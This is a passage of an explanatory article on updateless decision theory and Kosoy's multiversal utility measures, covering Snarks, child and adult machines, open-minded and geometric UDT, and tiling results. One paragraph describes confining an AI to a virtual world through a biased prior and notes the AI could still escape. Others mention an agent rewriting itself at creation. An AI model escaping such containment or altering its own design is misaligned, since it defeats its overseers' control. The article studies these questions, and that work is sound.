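Kosoy calls an agent of this kind a "proto-agent", since it isn't quite an updateless agent. It doesn't know what it values until it reads the storage. It also doesn't know which of its realizations elsewhere to treat as the same agent, because those that read different descriptions will pursue different goals. Kosoy saw the variant as a way to reason about agents that don't know their own utility functions, and expected it to be useful in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

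### A request for a thermostat

Even readers who knew the subject found the second measure hard to follow. One reader, whose work Kosoy had used, put off reading the post for several days and compared the effort to memorizing an alphabet of abbreviations. He or she couldn't tell which parts were new and asked for a version in the standard terms of logic or computer science. Kosoy explained the aim again in a reply and then wrote *Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood*, which describes the measure in words before giving any formula.

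A reader of that post asked to see the calculation for a fully specified device, such as a 32-bit adder circuit or a thermostat. Kosoy answered that a literal calculation would be very complicated, because the Solomonoff measure is incomputable and the logical probabilities involve counting weighted proofs. Kosoy also wasn't sure anyone had yet found the right definition of those probabilities. An artificial simplification might work, such as replacing the set of all computable universes with a set a computer could handle.

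An example with a thermostat and two universes illustrates such a simplification. The thermostat senses whether a room is cold or warm and turns a heater on or off, so it has only four possible programs. Utility is people's average comfort. The first universe has a weight of 2/3 and contains the thermostat in a cool room. The second has a weight of 1/3, and nobody there has built the thermostat, but engineers in a hot country have worked out what its program would be and run their own heaters by the same rule.

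| Program | Comfort in the room | Comfort in the hot country | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Always heat | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Never heat | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Heat when warm | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Both measures rank the sensible program first, but they differ in how they rank the two that ignore the temperature. The first counts only the room, where constant heating is better than none, while the second also counts the hot country, where it is much worse. These numbers rest on an assumed link between the thermostat's program and the engineers' heaters. In the full measure, that link would have to come from the proofs, and even with four programs someone would have to weigh them for every pair of T and D.

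## Utility functions defined on every possible universe

The thermostat example assumed somebody could measure people's comfort in both universes. The second measure's utility function must also score every other universe, and most of these contain nothing resembling a person or a room. Kosoy calls this the ontology problem, where an ontology is the set of things in a model of the world.

The same problem arises for an agent that changes its theory of physics. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the goal's meaning becomes unclear. AIXI avoids such a crisis because its goal is defined by a reward signal, which doesn't depend on any theory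 of the world. De Blanc rejects that solution because the agent may manipulate the signal.

De Blanc's own remedy translates each state of the new model into probabilities over the states of the old one, choosing the translation that makes the two models' predictions as similar as possible. In a small test, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that there are five. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors and split the middle position of the new corridor about evenly between the two middle positions of the old one, so the agent still heads for the right end. De Blanc concedes that the method is too slow for large models. The method also requires a particular new model to translate, whereas the second measure requires values for all universes in advance.

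### Counting gliders in any sequence

Kosoy sketched a more general construction in March 2014 and explained it in a 2015 post, *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. It covers all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Together, these sequences stand in for the broadest of the four kinds of multiverse described in *Parallel Universes* (2003) by the physicist Max Tegmark, the kind that contains every mathematical structure. Tegmark later argued in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) that our physical world is itself a mathematical structure. Kosoy's construction doesn't require this, because the sequences can be treated as candidates for the universe the agent is in.

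The construction starts from a reference world in which the goal is easy to define, and Kosoy uses the Game of Life. At each step, a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbors were on, stays as it was if exactly two were, and otherwise turns off. The agent wants as many gliders (small traveling patterns) as possible. To extend this goal to every sequence, Kosoy proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a decoding that turns any sequence of bits into a history of the grid. Each sequence gives a different history, and most of the histories break the rules.
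2. At each time t, count the gliders among the cells that obey the rules. Call this number g_t.
3. Count the cells that break the rules, b_t.
4. Add up the results, giving later times less weight:

U(x) = Σ β^t · (g_t − γ · b_t).

The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1, and the positive number γ is the penalty for each cell that breaks the rules. If γ is 0.1, a moment with 4 gliders and 10 such cells counts as 3, which is better than a moment with 2 gliders and no such cells. If γ is 0.3, the first moment counts as only 1. Kosoy's 2014 sketch also allowed other treatments of the rule-breaking cells, such as ignoring them or scoring the boundary around them. Each treatment adds their value to that of the lawful cells, so the agent doesn't assume that its universe obeys the Game of Life, though it may strongly prefer one that does.

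The sum includes only cells that a signal from a chosen starting point could reach. Their number grows slowly enough that the discount keeps U bounded. Kosoy requires a bounded utility function because a computable unbounded one almost always has an infinite or undefined average. Each extra bit of program length halves a universe's weight, but the largest utility that programs of a given length can produce may grow faster than any computable function of that length.

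Kosoy expects human values to have a similar form, with the Game of Life replaced by an innate model of people, their emotions and their relationships. An agent with such a utility function would care about anything a short program can translate into those terms. That includes biological humans and detailed computer emulations of their brains.

### How much the decoding matters

Kosoy gave three examples of decodings, which turn the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 into different cells.

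| Decoding | Resulting cells |
|---|---|
| 1 means on | off, on, on, off, on |
| 0 means on | on, off, off, on, off |
| On if the number of 1s so far is odd | off, on, off, off, on |

A sequence that contains many gliders under one decoding may contain none under another. The average over all sequences depends less on the decoding, for the same reason that changing the reference machine alters weights only by a bounded factor. If a program produces a grid history under the first decoding, attaching a K-bit converter to the program produces the same history under the second, so the history keeps at least a fraction 2^(−K) of its weight.

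The bound is just as loose. If the converter in each direction is 50 bits long, the relative weight of two histories can shift by a factor of about 10³⁰.

One commenter pointed out that the factor does more harm here than in prediction, because observations correct a predictor but not a utility function. The commenter also described a decoding that makes the agent take a silly action whenever it sees a certain signal. The decoding gives extra weight to histories in which that action happens to be right, and its description is hardly longer than the silly rule's.

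Kosoy agreed that the weights of histories depend on the decoding, but replied that a decoding with this effect is about as complex as a reference machine with the same effect. This shows that the decoding adds no new kind of problem, but it doesn't reduce the existing problem of choosing a reference machine. Programmers who have chosen a reference machine still have to choose a decoding with the same care.

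### Caring about the distant future

With a discount factor of 0.95, an event at step 1,000 counts for about 5 × 10⁻²³ as much as an immediate one. It counts for much more in the multiverse because, for any program that generates a universe, another program runs the first, discards the first 990 steps and prints the rest. The event then happens at step 10, where discounting multiplies its weight by about 0.6. If the instruction to discard 990 steps takes 25 bits, this shortened universe alone gives the event a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, hundreds of trillions of times its original weight.

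An agent that averages over all universes cares about the distant future even if its utility function gives that future little weight, because the late part of every universe is the beginning of another. The effective weight of step t falls roughly as 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the complexity of the number t. This weight never falls below c/(t log² t), for some constant c, and it gives the agent a planning horizon that grows faster than any computable function. Hutter had already considered it as a discount for AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). Kim and Lee proved guarantees for universal agents, but only for discounts that shrink faster than some fixed rate, so the guarantees don't apply to this slower one.

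The weight also falls unevenly. Step 10¹⁰⁰, for example, has a very short description. If that description takes 30 bits, the step has more weight than most steps after the first billion or so.

### The button that nobody presses

Weakening the discount is safe, but removing it can lead an agent to put off its goal forever. Suppose an agent can press a button at any step, and its utility is 1 if it ever does and 0 otherwise. Waiting one more step never lowers the utility it can achieve, because it can still press the button later. If it reasons like this at every step, it never presses the button and gets 0.

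The name "procrastination paradox" comes from research on agents that trust their successors. *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's note from a December 2013 workshop, presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories of arithmetic, each of which proves that the next one is sound. Such theories can be true only of number systems with extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. Roughly, every agent in a chain could then be sure that a later agent will press the button, even though none presses it at any ordinary step.

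*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains an earlier example, in which working n days in a row earns n² days of holiday. An agent that lives for 110 days does best by working for 10 days and then resting for 100. An agent with a longer life does best by working longer before it rests, and an agent that lives forever never stops working.

Kosoy blames the utility function. Let x_n be the history in which the agent presses the button only at step n. As n increases, x_n agrees with the history of never pressing for longer and longer, so the histories converge to it. Their utilities do not, because every x_n has a utility of 1 and never pressing has 0. Kosoy therefore requires utility functions to be upper semicontinuous. This means that whenever a series of histories converges to x,

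U(x) ≥ lim sup U(x_n),

so the limit can't suddenly be worse than the histories that approach it.

Suppose an agent waits only when waiting doesn't lower v, the best utility it can still reach. After any number of steps, some possible continuation has a utility equal to v or as close to it as we like. These continuations share longer and longer beginnings with the agent's actual history, so they converge to it. By upper semicontinuity, the actual history has a utility of at least v, so an agent that waits forever loses nothing. If pressing at step n is instead worth 2^(−n), waiting halves the best utility the agent can reach, so it presses immediately. Kosoy states, without giving the proof, that upper semicontinuity also resolves the paradox in the sense of Yudkowsky's note.

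The second measure already excludes the original button function because it allows only computable utility functions. These are all continuous, so events that happen late enough can change the utility only slightly. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant doubted that people's values are continuous. Continuity implies that a wonderful civilization that lasts long enough and then dies out is almost as good as one that never ends.

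Upper semicontinuity is less demanding than continuity. Kosoy's example gives T years of life a utility of 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a constant, and endless life a utility of 2. The condition allows this jump because the limit is better than the histories that approach it. It does exclude wanting something to happen eventually without caring when. Some people may have such wishes, but that alone gives them no reason to act on any particular day.

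### Why care more about simple universes?

In the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Wei Dai questioned the Solomonoff measure. Dai had once suggested that the value of each part of a universe should be limited by how easy that part is to locate. Yudkowsky found it suspicious that later events would matter less just because locating them takes more information. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that without some penalty for remote places, Boltzmann brains would dominate any utility calculation.

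Dai accepted the need for a penalty but asked why it should be this one. Dai saw no reason to care much more about a huge but easily defined time in an endless universe than about a random time of similar size. Dai suggested that the Solomonoff measure may only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care about each universe, without determining how much it should.

Kosoy first answered by describing the multiverse as a universal machine running on every possible random input. In this picture, parts of a universe that are easy to locate appear more often at the start of the machine's outputs, so there are more copies of them to care about. Dai asked how anyone could know that reality is like this, and which universal machine is running. Dai also asked why only the output should count. A machine that prints a universe from some enormous but easily defined time onward still has to compute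 everything before that time. If those unprinted steps counted too, the easily defined time would lose most of its advantage.

Kosoy admitted that the question about the machine was easier to answer from the opposite point of view. A decision depends only on the product of each universe's weight and its utility, so changing the machine amounts to changing the utility function. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* had listed a similar view, in which all possible worlds are real and a probability represents how much one cares about each. An alternative view is that some worlds are more real than others.

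This removes the need to find the correct machine but also gives up the claim that simple universes deserve more concern. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a universe with a weight of 2^(−40) can add at most a trillionth to the total, and the utility function can make it count for less. That is close to Dai's suggestion that the measure is only a limit. Kosoy noted that a computable utility function still can't entirely cancel the extra weight of easily defined places.

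### Universes that no program can generate

The Solomonoff measure gives no weight to universes whose laws are incomputable. Dai proposed replacing its universal machine with one that can consult an oracle, but didn't know how to make an agent care about all mathematical structures. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai's 2012 list, argues that any formal replacement would have a similar gap. A device that decides every statement in a sufficiently strong logic has no description within that logic, so a prior based on the logic would give it probability 0.

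Kosoy considered an alien artifact that seems to report correctly whether any program will halt. Nobody could confirm that it is always right. A simpler hypothesis is that it reports whatever ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove. Dai replied that an artifact limited to ZFC would sometimes fail to answer, and that if this one always answered, further tests could rule out every simple theory it might be using.

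Kosoy then tried a different argument. Call an infinite sequence testable if some program can read any sequence bit by bit and keep revising the probability that it is the one in question, so that the probability approaches 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Kosoy claimed that every testable sequence is computable. This is correct, and the proof is short. After some point, the test's probability for the right sequence stays above 1/2, and every other sequence must fall below 1/2 at some later step. A program can therefore find each bit of the right sequence by trying both values and waiting until every continuation of the wrong one has failed. (The waiting always ends, because the test reads only finitely many bits before each answer and each bit has only two possible values.)

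So a test of this kind could not make a computable agent certain that the artifact was a true halting oracle, but the agent could still use one. A comment on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* points out that an ordinary program can learn to predict that any program the artifact classifies as never halting will keep running.

None of this shows that an agent should place no value on incomputable universes, since people can care about things they can't verify. Dai thought the assumption might well be right but wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built it into an AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it. Kosoy saw this as part of a wider problem. Human reasoning doesn't rest on a fixed set of formal assumptions, so something is likely to be lost whenever people hand control to a system whose reasoning does.

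### Finding gliders in physics

Another objection is that a simple decoding of the laws of physics won't reveal the gliders in a Game of Life running on a laptop, because those gliders are patterns of electric charge. One commenter argued that the decoding would have to recognize gliders in physical matter, and that defining it would take most of the effort. The alternative is to hope that the Solomonoff measure gives more weight to programs that describe the world in terms of gliders as well as particles. The commenter expected it to favor plain physics. Even if it did favor descriptions at several levels, they might not be the levels people use, and a cosmic ray that flipped one cell would spoil an exact match.

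Kosoy answered that the decoding can stay simple because the sum already contains programs that do the recognizing. Let P be a program that generates our universe, and let h be a program that reads the laptop's cells from P's output and prints them in the format the decoding requires. Running P and then h is also a program, so the sum includes it. Kosoy expects h to be fairly short because the laptop stores its cells in a regular way. The cosmic ray isn't a problem either, because U subtracts only a small penalty for the flipped cell and still counts the gliders around it.

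The combined program may have very little weight. If h takes 200 bits, the weight is about 10⁻⁶⁰ of P's. A much shorter program can print a grid full of gliders without simulating physics, but the agent has no influence on that grid, so it cancels out of the comparison between actions. The programs whose output an agent in our universe can influence mostly run something like P first.

The reply seems sound for gliders, which have an exact definition. For human values, the difficulty shifts to specifying the reference world. Somebody would have to write down the innate model of people and their emotions precisely enough for a program to count what matters in it, and Kosoy's construction doesn't provide a way to do that.

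### Using a theory of physics

An agent can't evaluate a sum over all programs. Scientists instead find a theory and work out what follows from it. *The Role of Physics in UDT*, Kosoy's 2015 sequel, explains how an updateless agent could do something similar without updating its prior. The post assumes that the agent chooses a policy only for universes in which it makes certain observations, and that these observations support some theory of physics. The theory must give odds for the universe's starting conditions as well as its laws.

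The obvious shortcut is to average the utility over the universes that the theory describes and treat everything else as a constant. This fails because the theory describes universes in its own natural encoding, while the utility function expects the encoding of its reference world. Kosoy therefore adds a set of short, fast programs that convert one encoding into another. In simplified notation, the value of a policy π is approximately

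C + w · Σ_r 2^(−L(r)) · E[U(r(x)) | π].

Here x is a universe drawn according to the theory, r is a conversion program of L(r) bits, and w is a constant weight for the theory. C covers the universes where the theory is false, assuming the choice of policy makes no difference there.

An invented example with three conversions shows how the sum brings the two encodings together.

| Conversion | Length in bits | Average utility under policy A | Average utility under policy B |
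|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rearranges the data into a Game of Life grid | 8 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Scrambles the data | 12 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The shortest conversion contributes by far the most to both totals, but it adds the same amount to each, so it doesn't affect the choice. The 8-bit conversion adds 0.5/256, or about 0.002, more to A's total than to B's, and the scrambled version adds only about 0.00001 more to B's. The agent therefore chooses A, as it would if somebody had told it which conversion revealed the gliders.

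The approximation relies on estimates made under logical uncertainty being roughly consistent when easy calculations relate them. For example, an agent's estimate of twice some hard-to-compute number should be about twice its estimate of that number. Kosoy expects this to hold if the conversions are fast enough for the agent's computing power. The post doesn't explain how a theory's description of the universe relates to what an agent inside it observes. Kosoy planned to cover that next, followed by quantum mechanics and eternal inflation, the theory that new regions of space keep forming without end.

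## Whether an updateless program can outgrow its prior

The second updateless measure averages over all universes under a fixed prior, so a program's observations cannot change the weights in its score. A program may still score well by learning, as the agent in Dai's urn example did by revising its estimate after every draw. But some priors give the highest score to a program that learns nothing. Kosoy described such a prior in 2014, soon after proposing the measure.

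### A reward for blank code

Kosoy imagines a universe of creatures called Snarks, who immediately produce a huge amount of utility when they see a robot whose machine code is all zeros. If the robot has any other code, they eat it and produce a huge amount of negative utility. Suppose the Snark universe has a weight of 0.9 and utilities run from 0 to 1.

| Program | Snark universe (weight 0.9) | Other universes (weight 0.1) | Score |
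|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Capable program | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The zero program ranks first, as it would whenever the Snark universe had more than about 41% of the weight. The definition allows such a prior because, for any finite set of computable universes and any positive weights that add up to less than 1, some reference machine assigns those weights to those universes.

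AIXI can also go wrong under a bad prior, as Leike and Hutter's trap shows, but Kosoy argues that programs inside the world are worse off, partly because their code itself has effects. AIXI's environments respond only to actions, so a cautious policy can do what a likely environment requires and switch to useful work if evidence rules that environment out. No program can hedge against Snarks this way. An instruction like "if there are no Snarks, start working" isn't all zeros, so Snarks would eat the robot that contained it.

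Limited computing power is the other reason. Suppose one universe has 99% of the weight, and a program that spends some of its time learning gets 0.02 less utility there than a program built only for that universe. In all the other universes, learning raises utility from 0.1 to 0.8. The learner loses 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.020, and gains 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, so the program that can't learn ranks higher. AIXI doesn't face this trade-off because it has unlimited computing power.

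The second measure uses two priors, and Kosoy worries less about the one over physical universes. It can count as part of the goal, so the storage device that holds the utility function could also hold the universal machine that defines this prior. The other prior, over the processes that put a program into the ideal machine, is harder to handle because it determines where in the multiverse the program appears. If this prior puts most of its weight on processes that build robots among Snarks, a sensible prior over physical universes doesn't help.

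### A child that writes the adult's program

Kosoy's repair lets one program learn about the world before another acts in it. The hardware consists of an adult machine, which can act through its outputs, and a child machine. The child machine receives the same inputs as the adult machine and can read the stored utility function and at least the adult machine's outputs. It has no outputs of its own, but it can write freely to a "template memory". The contents of this memory become the adult machine's program at the "end of childhood", a moment that the human operator chooses.

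The measure now scores programs for the child machine. In the notation used for the second measure with a storage device, the score of a child program q is

I(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[ u(Y(D); X(T)) | Q(X(T)) = Q*(X(T); q) ] ] | N ].

Q(X(T)) now means the contents of the template memory at the end of childhood. Q*(X(T); q) means what the template memory would contain if the child machine had run q on the inputs it receives in the ideal universe X(T). The innate model N covers both machines and the step that reprograms the adult. D is now a program for the universal machine described in storage.

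In the second measure, the supposition after the vertical bar fixed the code of the program being scored, which is how the zeros got their reward. The new supposition fixes only what the child writes. Two child programs that always write the same thing therefore get the same score, and Snarks can't raise or lower a child's score by reacting to its code.

Snarks can still reward an adult machine full of zeros, but a child can find out whether there are any Snarks before it writes.

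| What the child writes | Snark universe | Other universes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zeros | 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Always the capable program | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Zeros if it finds Snarks, otherwise the capable program | 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

The child that looks first has the highest score. But if the Snarks stay hidden until childhood ends, no child can tell the universes apart, and always writing zeros scores highest again. Kosoy suggests that the adult machine run a demonstration program during childhood that tries out its outputs and explores, to give the child as much information as possible. That would help against many bad priors, but not against one that favors universes where the danger appears only after childhood.

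The child's score also doesn't depend on the heat its calculations give off, whether anyone reads its code, or the chance that its hardware will fail. The child is therefore outside the world, like AIXI, and only the program it writes is part of the world. In effect, Kosoy restored some of the original measure's separation between agent and world because learning seemed to require it.

Kosoy wanted a theorem showing that the new score depends only weakly on the reference machine, but the 2014 proposal neither states nor proves one. Kosoy also expected a similar bias in the probabilities of mathematical facts and proposed an even earlier stage, the "fetus", that would receive no outside input and learn only mathematics.

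Kosoy saw a possible use for a prior that an agent can't outgrow. A child without outputs is less dangerous than an adult, but the program it writes might do harm merely by existing, for example if anyone who read it felt compelled to run it. Kosoy proposed connecting both machines only to a virtual world and choosing a prior that favors this world so strongly that the AI has no reason to infer the real one. The AI could still escape if it found a method that worked in many different universes.

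### Paying every week

Snarks matter only under a peculiar prior. A broader objection is that an updateless agent never stops making sacrifices for universes it knows it isn't in.

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, published in August 2024, illustrates this with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega comes back every week, asks for another $100 and says it is still using the original coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the player $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the player would pay. After 100 weeks, the player has handed over $10,000. UDT recommends paying forever, because the prior still gives the two results equal probability, and each payment is still worth $4,950 on average.

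Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week. For those who don't, a "counterlogical" version replaces Omega's coin with a binary digit of π. The player then pays week after week to benefit a world that contradicts mathematics.

These examples didn't persuade everyone who commented on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. One reader saw no difference between the weekly mugging and a single mugging paid in installments. That seems right, since the player learns nothing relevant after the first week. Another reader would pay every time for the coin but leaned towards never paying for the digit, because a different digit might be inconsistent with everything else the player has observed. Demski conceded that the weekly mugging convinces only people who already share the intuition.

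Demski's other example, Lizard World, is more like the problem with Snarks. Its inhabitants value ordinary updating for its own sake and reward agents whose policies follow it. An updateless agent that gives Lizard World enough weight refuses to pay Omega on Earth so that it can collect the lizards' reward. Suppose Lizard World has a probability of 1% and its reward is worth $1 million. Refusing is then worth $10,000 on average, while paying Omega is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. A lifetime of evidence that the agent lives on Earth doesn't change this calculation.

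UDT's answers to standard puzzles assume that nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski considers this implausible for any agent that has to learn, because learning requires a broad prior, which contains many strange worlds.

One reader replied that ordinary agents have the same problem. Someone who thinks it likely enough that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples won't eat apples either. Demski agreed but thought UDT was worse off because it also faces Lizard World, which is harder to deal with. An agent that updates can dismiss Lizard World as soon as it knows it is on Earth. Another reader suggested that lizards who reward updating might cancel out those who punish it. Demski doubted that everything would cancel, but withdrew the claim that a broad prior would probably prevent learning altogether. Demski instead claimed that an agent with such a prior will in many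 situations respond more to imaginary alternatives than to what it knows, unless somebody designs it to avoid the problem.

Kosoy's second measure has the same weakness, because Lizard World would keep its weight even if it didn't contain the program.

### Updating late

The name "open-minded updatelessness" comes from a July 2023 post by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author known as SMK. One of its originators explained in reply to Demski that the agent was meant to revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or thinks further about how to choose a prior. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary that Demski edited in 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

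Demski's essay proposes two conditions. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ the same prior updated on everything the agent has observed up to time n.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the ones that UDT would recommend with Pₙ as its prior.
- **Eventual Learning:** at time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) keeps growing without limit.

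Suppose an agent updates slowly, with f(t) equal to t/10, rounded down. In week 50 it acts on what it knew in week 5. If Omega uses the same coin toss every week, the agent pays for nine weeks and then stops, because from week 10 its prior includes the result. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent never stops paying, because each result is too recent to be in its prior. Demski wants an agent that does both. The definitions don't guarantee this, because they don't limit how fast the agent updates. With f(t) = t, it updates at once and never pays.

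The Eventual Learning condition achieves learning by changing the decision theory, while Learning-UDT can leave UDT as it is, provided the prior contains no world that depends forever on what the agent does in other worlds. Demski doesn't know whether anyone can construct such a prior that is still broad enough for learning.

An imaginary critic in Demski's essay rejects both routes. The critic argues that an agent that plans to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it won't. The critic adds that a programmer who excludes worlds like Lizard World from the prior has to explain why the real world isn't one of them. Demski grants that it may be, but compares the restriction to one already used in learning theory. No agent can safely learn by experiment if a single mistake might be fatal, so theorists often study worlds without such traps.

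Demski's main answer is that a reason need not be good just because it comes from the prior. Suppose programmers have two candidates for the prior that represents human beliefs and can't tell which is right, although a superintelligent AI could. If the AI gives the two candidates even odds and never updates, it may produce what people would regard as a catastrophe, because it keeps making sacrifices that only the wrong candidate recommends. Even the critic wants the AI to update on which candidate is right. Demski argues that people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

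A reader, cousin_it, doubted that this example requires departing from UDT. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An ordinary updateless agent does the calculation if it has time and otherwise opens neither. Demski's reply led to a more concrete proposal.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

The reply, which Demski develops in *Geometric UDT* (2025), concerns an AI that has to find out what people value. People value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI will learn which within seconds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. The wrong choice is worth 0.

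These figures assume that each goal concerns only the world in which people have it. But a goal might also count what the AI would have made in the other world, which would change the average utilities under the prior. Demski calls such goals "nosy neighbors", a name that came from a colleague known as Diffractor.

| Policy | Goals that count only their own world | Goals that count both worlds |
|---|---|---|
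| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Find out and make what people value | 95 | 95 |

With ordinary goals, UDT recommends finding out what people value, as cousin_it expected. With nosy goals, it recommends making rainbows whatever the AI learns, because rainbows are easier to make, so people who value puppies get none.

Anyone who cares about what happens in the Game of Life in the abstract already cares about a world that isn't real. Demski points out that the actual world can contain good information about other worlds, such as a detailed simulation, and that mathematics may describe them too. Kosoy's utility functions, which count gliders wherever a simple program can find them, seem to express the same kind of goal.

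Demski proposes treating each hypothesis as a party to a negotiation. If the negotiation fails, the AI follows the policy it would have chosen by ordinary updating. The AI chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback. In the example, the fallback gives 100 to the rainbow hypothesis and 90 to the puppy hypothesis. Any policy that is better for one is worse for the other, so no deal is possible, and the AI makes whatever people turn out to value.

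The 2024 essay applies an earlier version of the idea to counterfactual mugging. The player has $500, and Omega will come five times. Two versions of the player, one for each result of the coin toss, bargain over how often to pay.

| Payments | Final wealth if Omega rewards the player | Final wealth if Omega asks for money | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
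| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Average wealth is highest with five payments, but the product is highest with two. Demski admits that the analysis is only suggestive, because the player who pays gets nothing in return and would have no reason to bargain unless the mugging were part of a larger deal.

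Geometric UDT guarantees that expected utility under every hypothesis is at least as high as it would be with an AI that updates. With nosy goals, this doesn't ensure that people get what they want in their own world. Suppose the AI could make twice as many puppies in the rainbow lovers' world, and twice as many rainbows in the puppy lovers' world. If it made puppies in the first and rainbows in the second, utility would be 200 under the rainbow hypothesis and 180 under the puppy hypothesis, an improvement under both. Geometric UDT would choose this policy, so the rainbow lovers would live in a world full of puppies.

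The method also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. If people want as many puppies as possible under one hypothesis and as few as possible under another, no policy is better than the fallback under both, so the product can't rise above 0 without a loss under some hypothesis. The AI is then indifferent between the fallback and a policy that is better under all the other hypotheses. Demski notes that this would be common in machine learning, where the set of hypotheses often includes the opposite of each one. One possible remedy is to bargain only within a large coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes people's actual goals.

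A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't always make rainbows, if both hypotheses give the two worlds equal weight. Demski agrees that this would be right if people's values really were half rainbows and half puppies. But if the even odds describe ignorance about which one people value, always making rainbows has an even chance of avoidable disaster. Demski would give up some expected utility under the prior for a guarantee about people's true values, and the commenter would not.

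### How far back should an agent commit?

Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that UDT takes consistency too far. Wyeth regards a prior that captures nothing about reality as just a set of mistaken beliefs. An ordinary agent with reasonable priors will probably correct its mistaken beliefs eventually. An updateless agent keeps the commitments it would have made before it had any evidence, so any fault in its prior is much more harmful.

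UDT also doesn't specify how early those commitments start. Wyeth spent a week talking to people who work on updateless theories and found no agreement. In the strongest version, the commitments start before the agent existed, in case someone inspected its code when deciding whether to build it. At that point the agent would know nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish. In Dai's version, the agent also keeps its early beliefs about mathematics, so an agent that was once wrong about mathematics may follow a foolish strategy forever.

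Wyeth's alternative begins with evidential decision theory (EDT). The agent uses everything it knows now to choose a policy for the future and commits to it. LessWrong users call the resulting agent "Son of EDT". It should handle problems like Newcomb's as long as the original agent foresees them.

If this agent makes its commitments in the first week, after hearing the result of the first toss and learning that Omega will return, the weekly mugging distinguishes it from the other agents.

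| Agent | Same coin every week | New coin every week |
|---|---|---|
| Updates at once and judges each offer separately | Never pays | Never pays |
| Classic UDT | Always pays | Always pays |
| UDT that acts in week t on its knowledge from week t/10 | Pays for nine weeks | Always pays |
| Son of EDT | Never pays | Pays from the second week |

Son of EDT behaves appealingly here, but it shares some of UDT's problems. An agent that can rewrite itself may do so at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth answers that nobody should give a new agent that power unless they can undo the changes and restart it. The agent might also rewrite itself repeatedly in increasingly obscure ways, and its final policy might follow no clear theory.

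Dai defended taking a broad prior seriously, arguing that nobody can confidently rule out that all mathematical structures exist, or that people ought to care about them, so a decision theory has to allow for the possibility. Wyeth put the probability of such a multiverse at about one third but expected a superintelligence to dismiss it. Wyeth also thought the argument from simplicity was circular, because although a program that runs all other programs is very short, that matters only to someone who already measures reality by program length.

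If the weights are beliefs about which universe is real, an agent on Earth that still obeys the lizards has failed to learn. If they represent how much the agent cares about each universe, as Kosoy sometimes suggested, the same agent is making a sacrifice for something it values. Even on the second view, a programmer might have written the wrong weights, and the agent would have no reason to correct them.

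### Agents that keep their own rules

Demski's critic argued that an agent that plans to update later will want to rewrite itself to prevent the update. This argument is stronger if agents that follow UDT don't want to rewrite themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch theorems to that effect, which they call "tiling" results because the same design repeats over time, like tiles across a floor.

Their simplest theorem concerns the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on its outward behavior, not on whether the agent produced that behavior by modifying itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it. By fairness the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

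Snarks violate this kind of fairness because they reward a robot for its code. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases where code has effects of its own, and those cases led Kosoy to score programs instead of policies. The child machine's score is fair in a similar way, since it depends only on what the child writes.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. An agent that has already chosen its whole policy doesn't need to trust its later self, because that later self has nothing left to decide. They therefore study Dai's original version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time, but they have to assume that the agent faces none of the coordination problems that led Dai to revise that version.

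In a further theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure without knowing which actions it will choose. This comes closer to real trust, but the agent must either know or overestimate how good its later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it.

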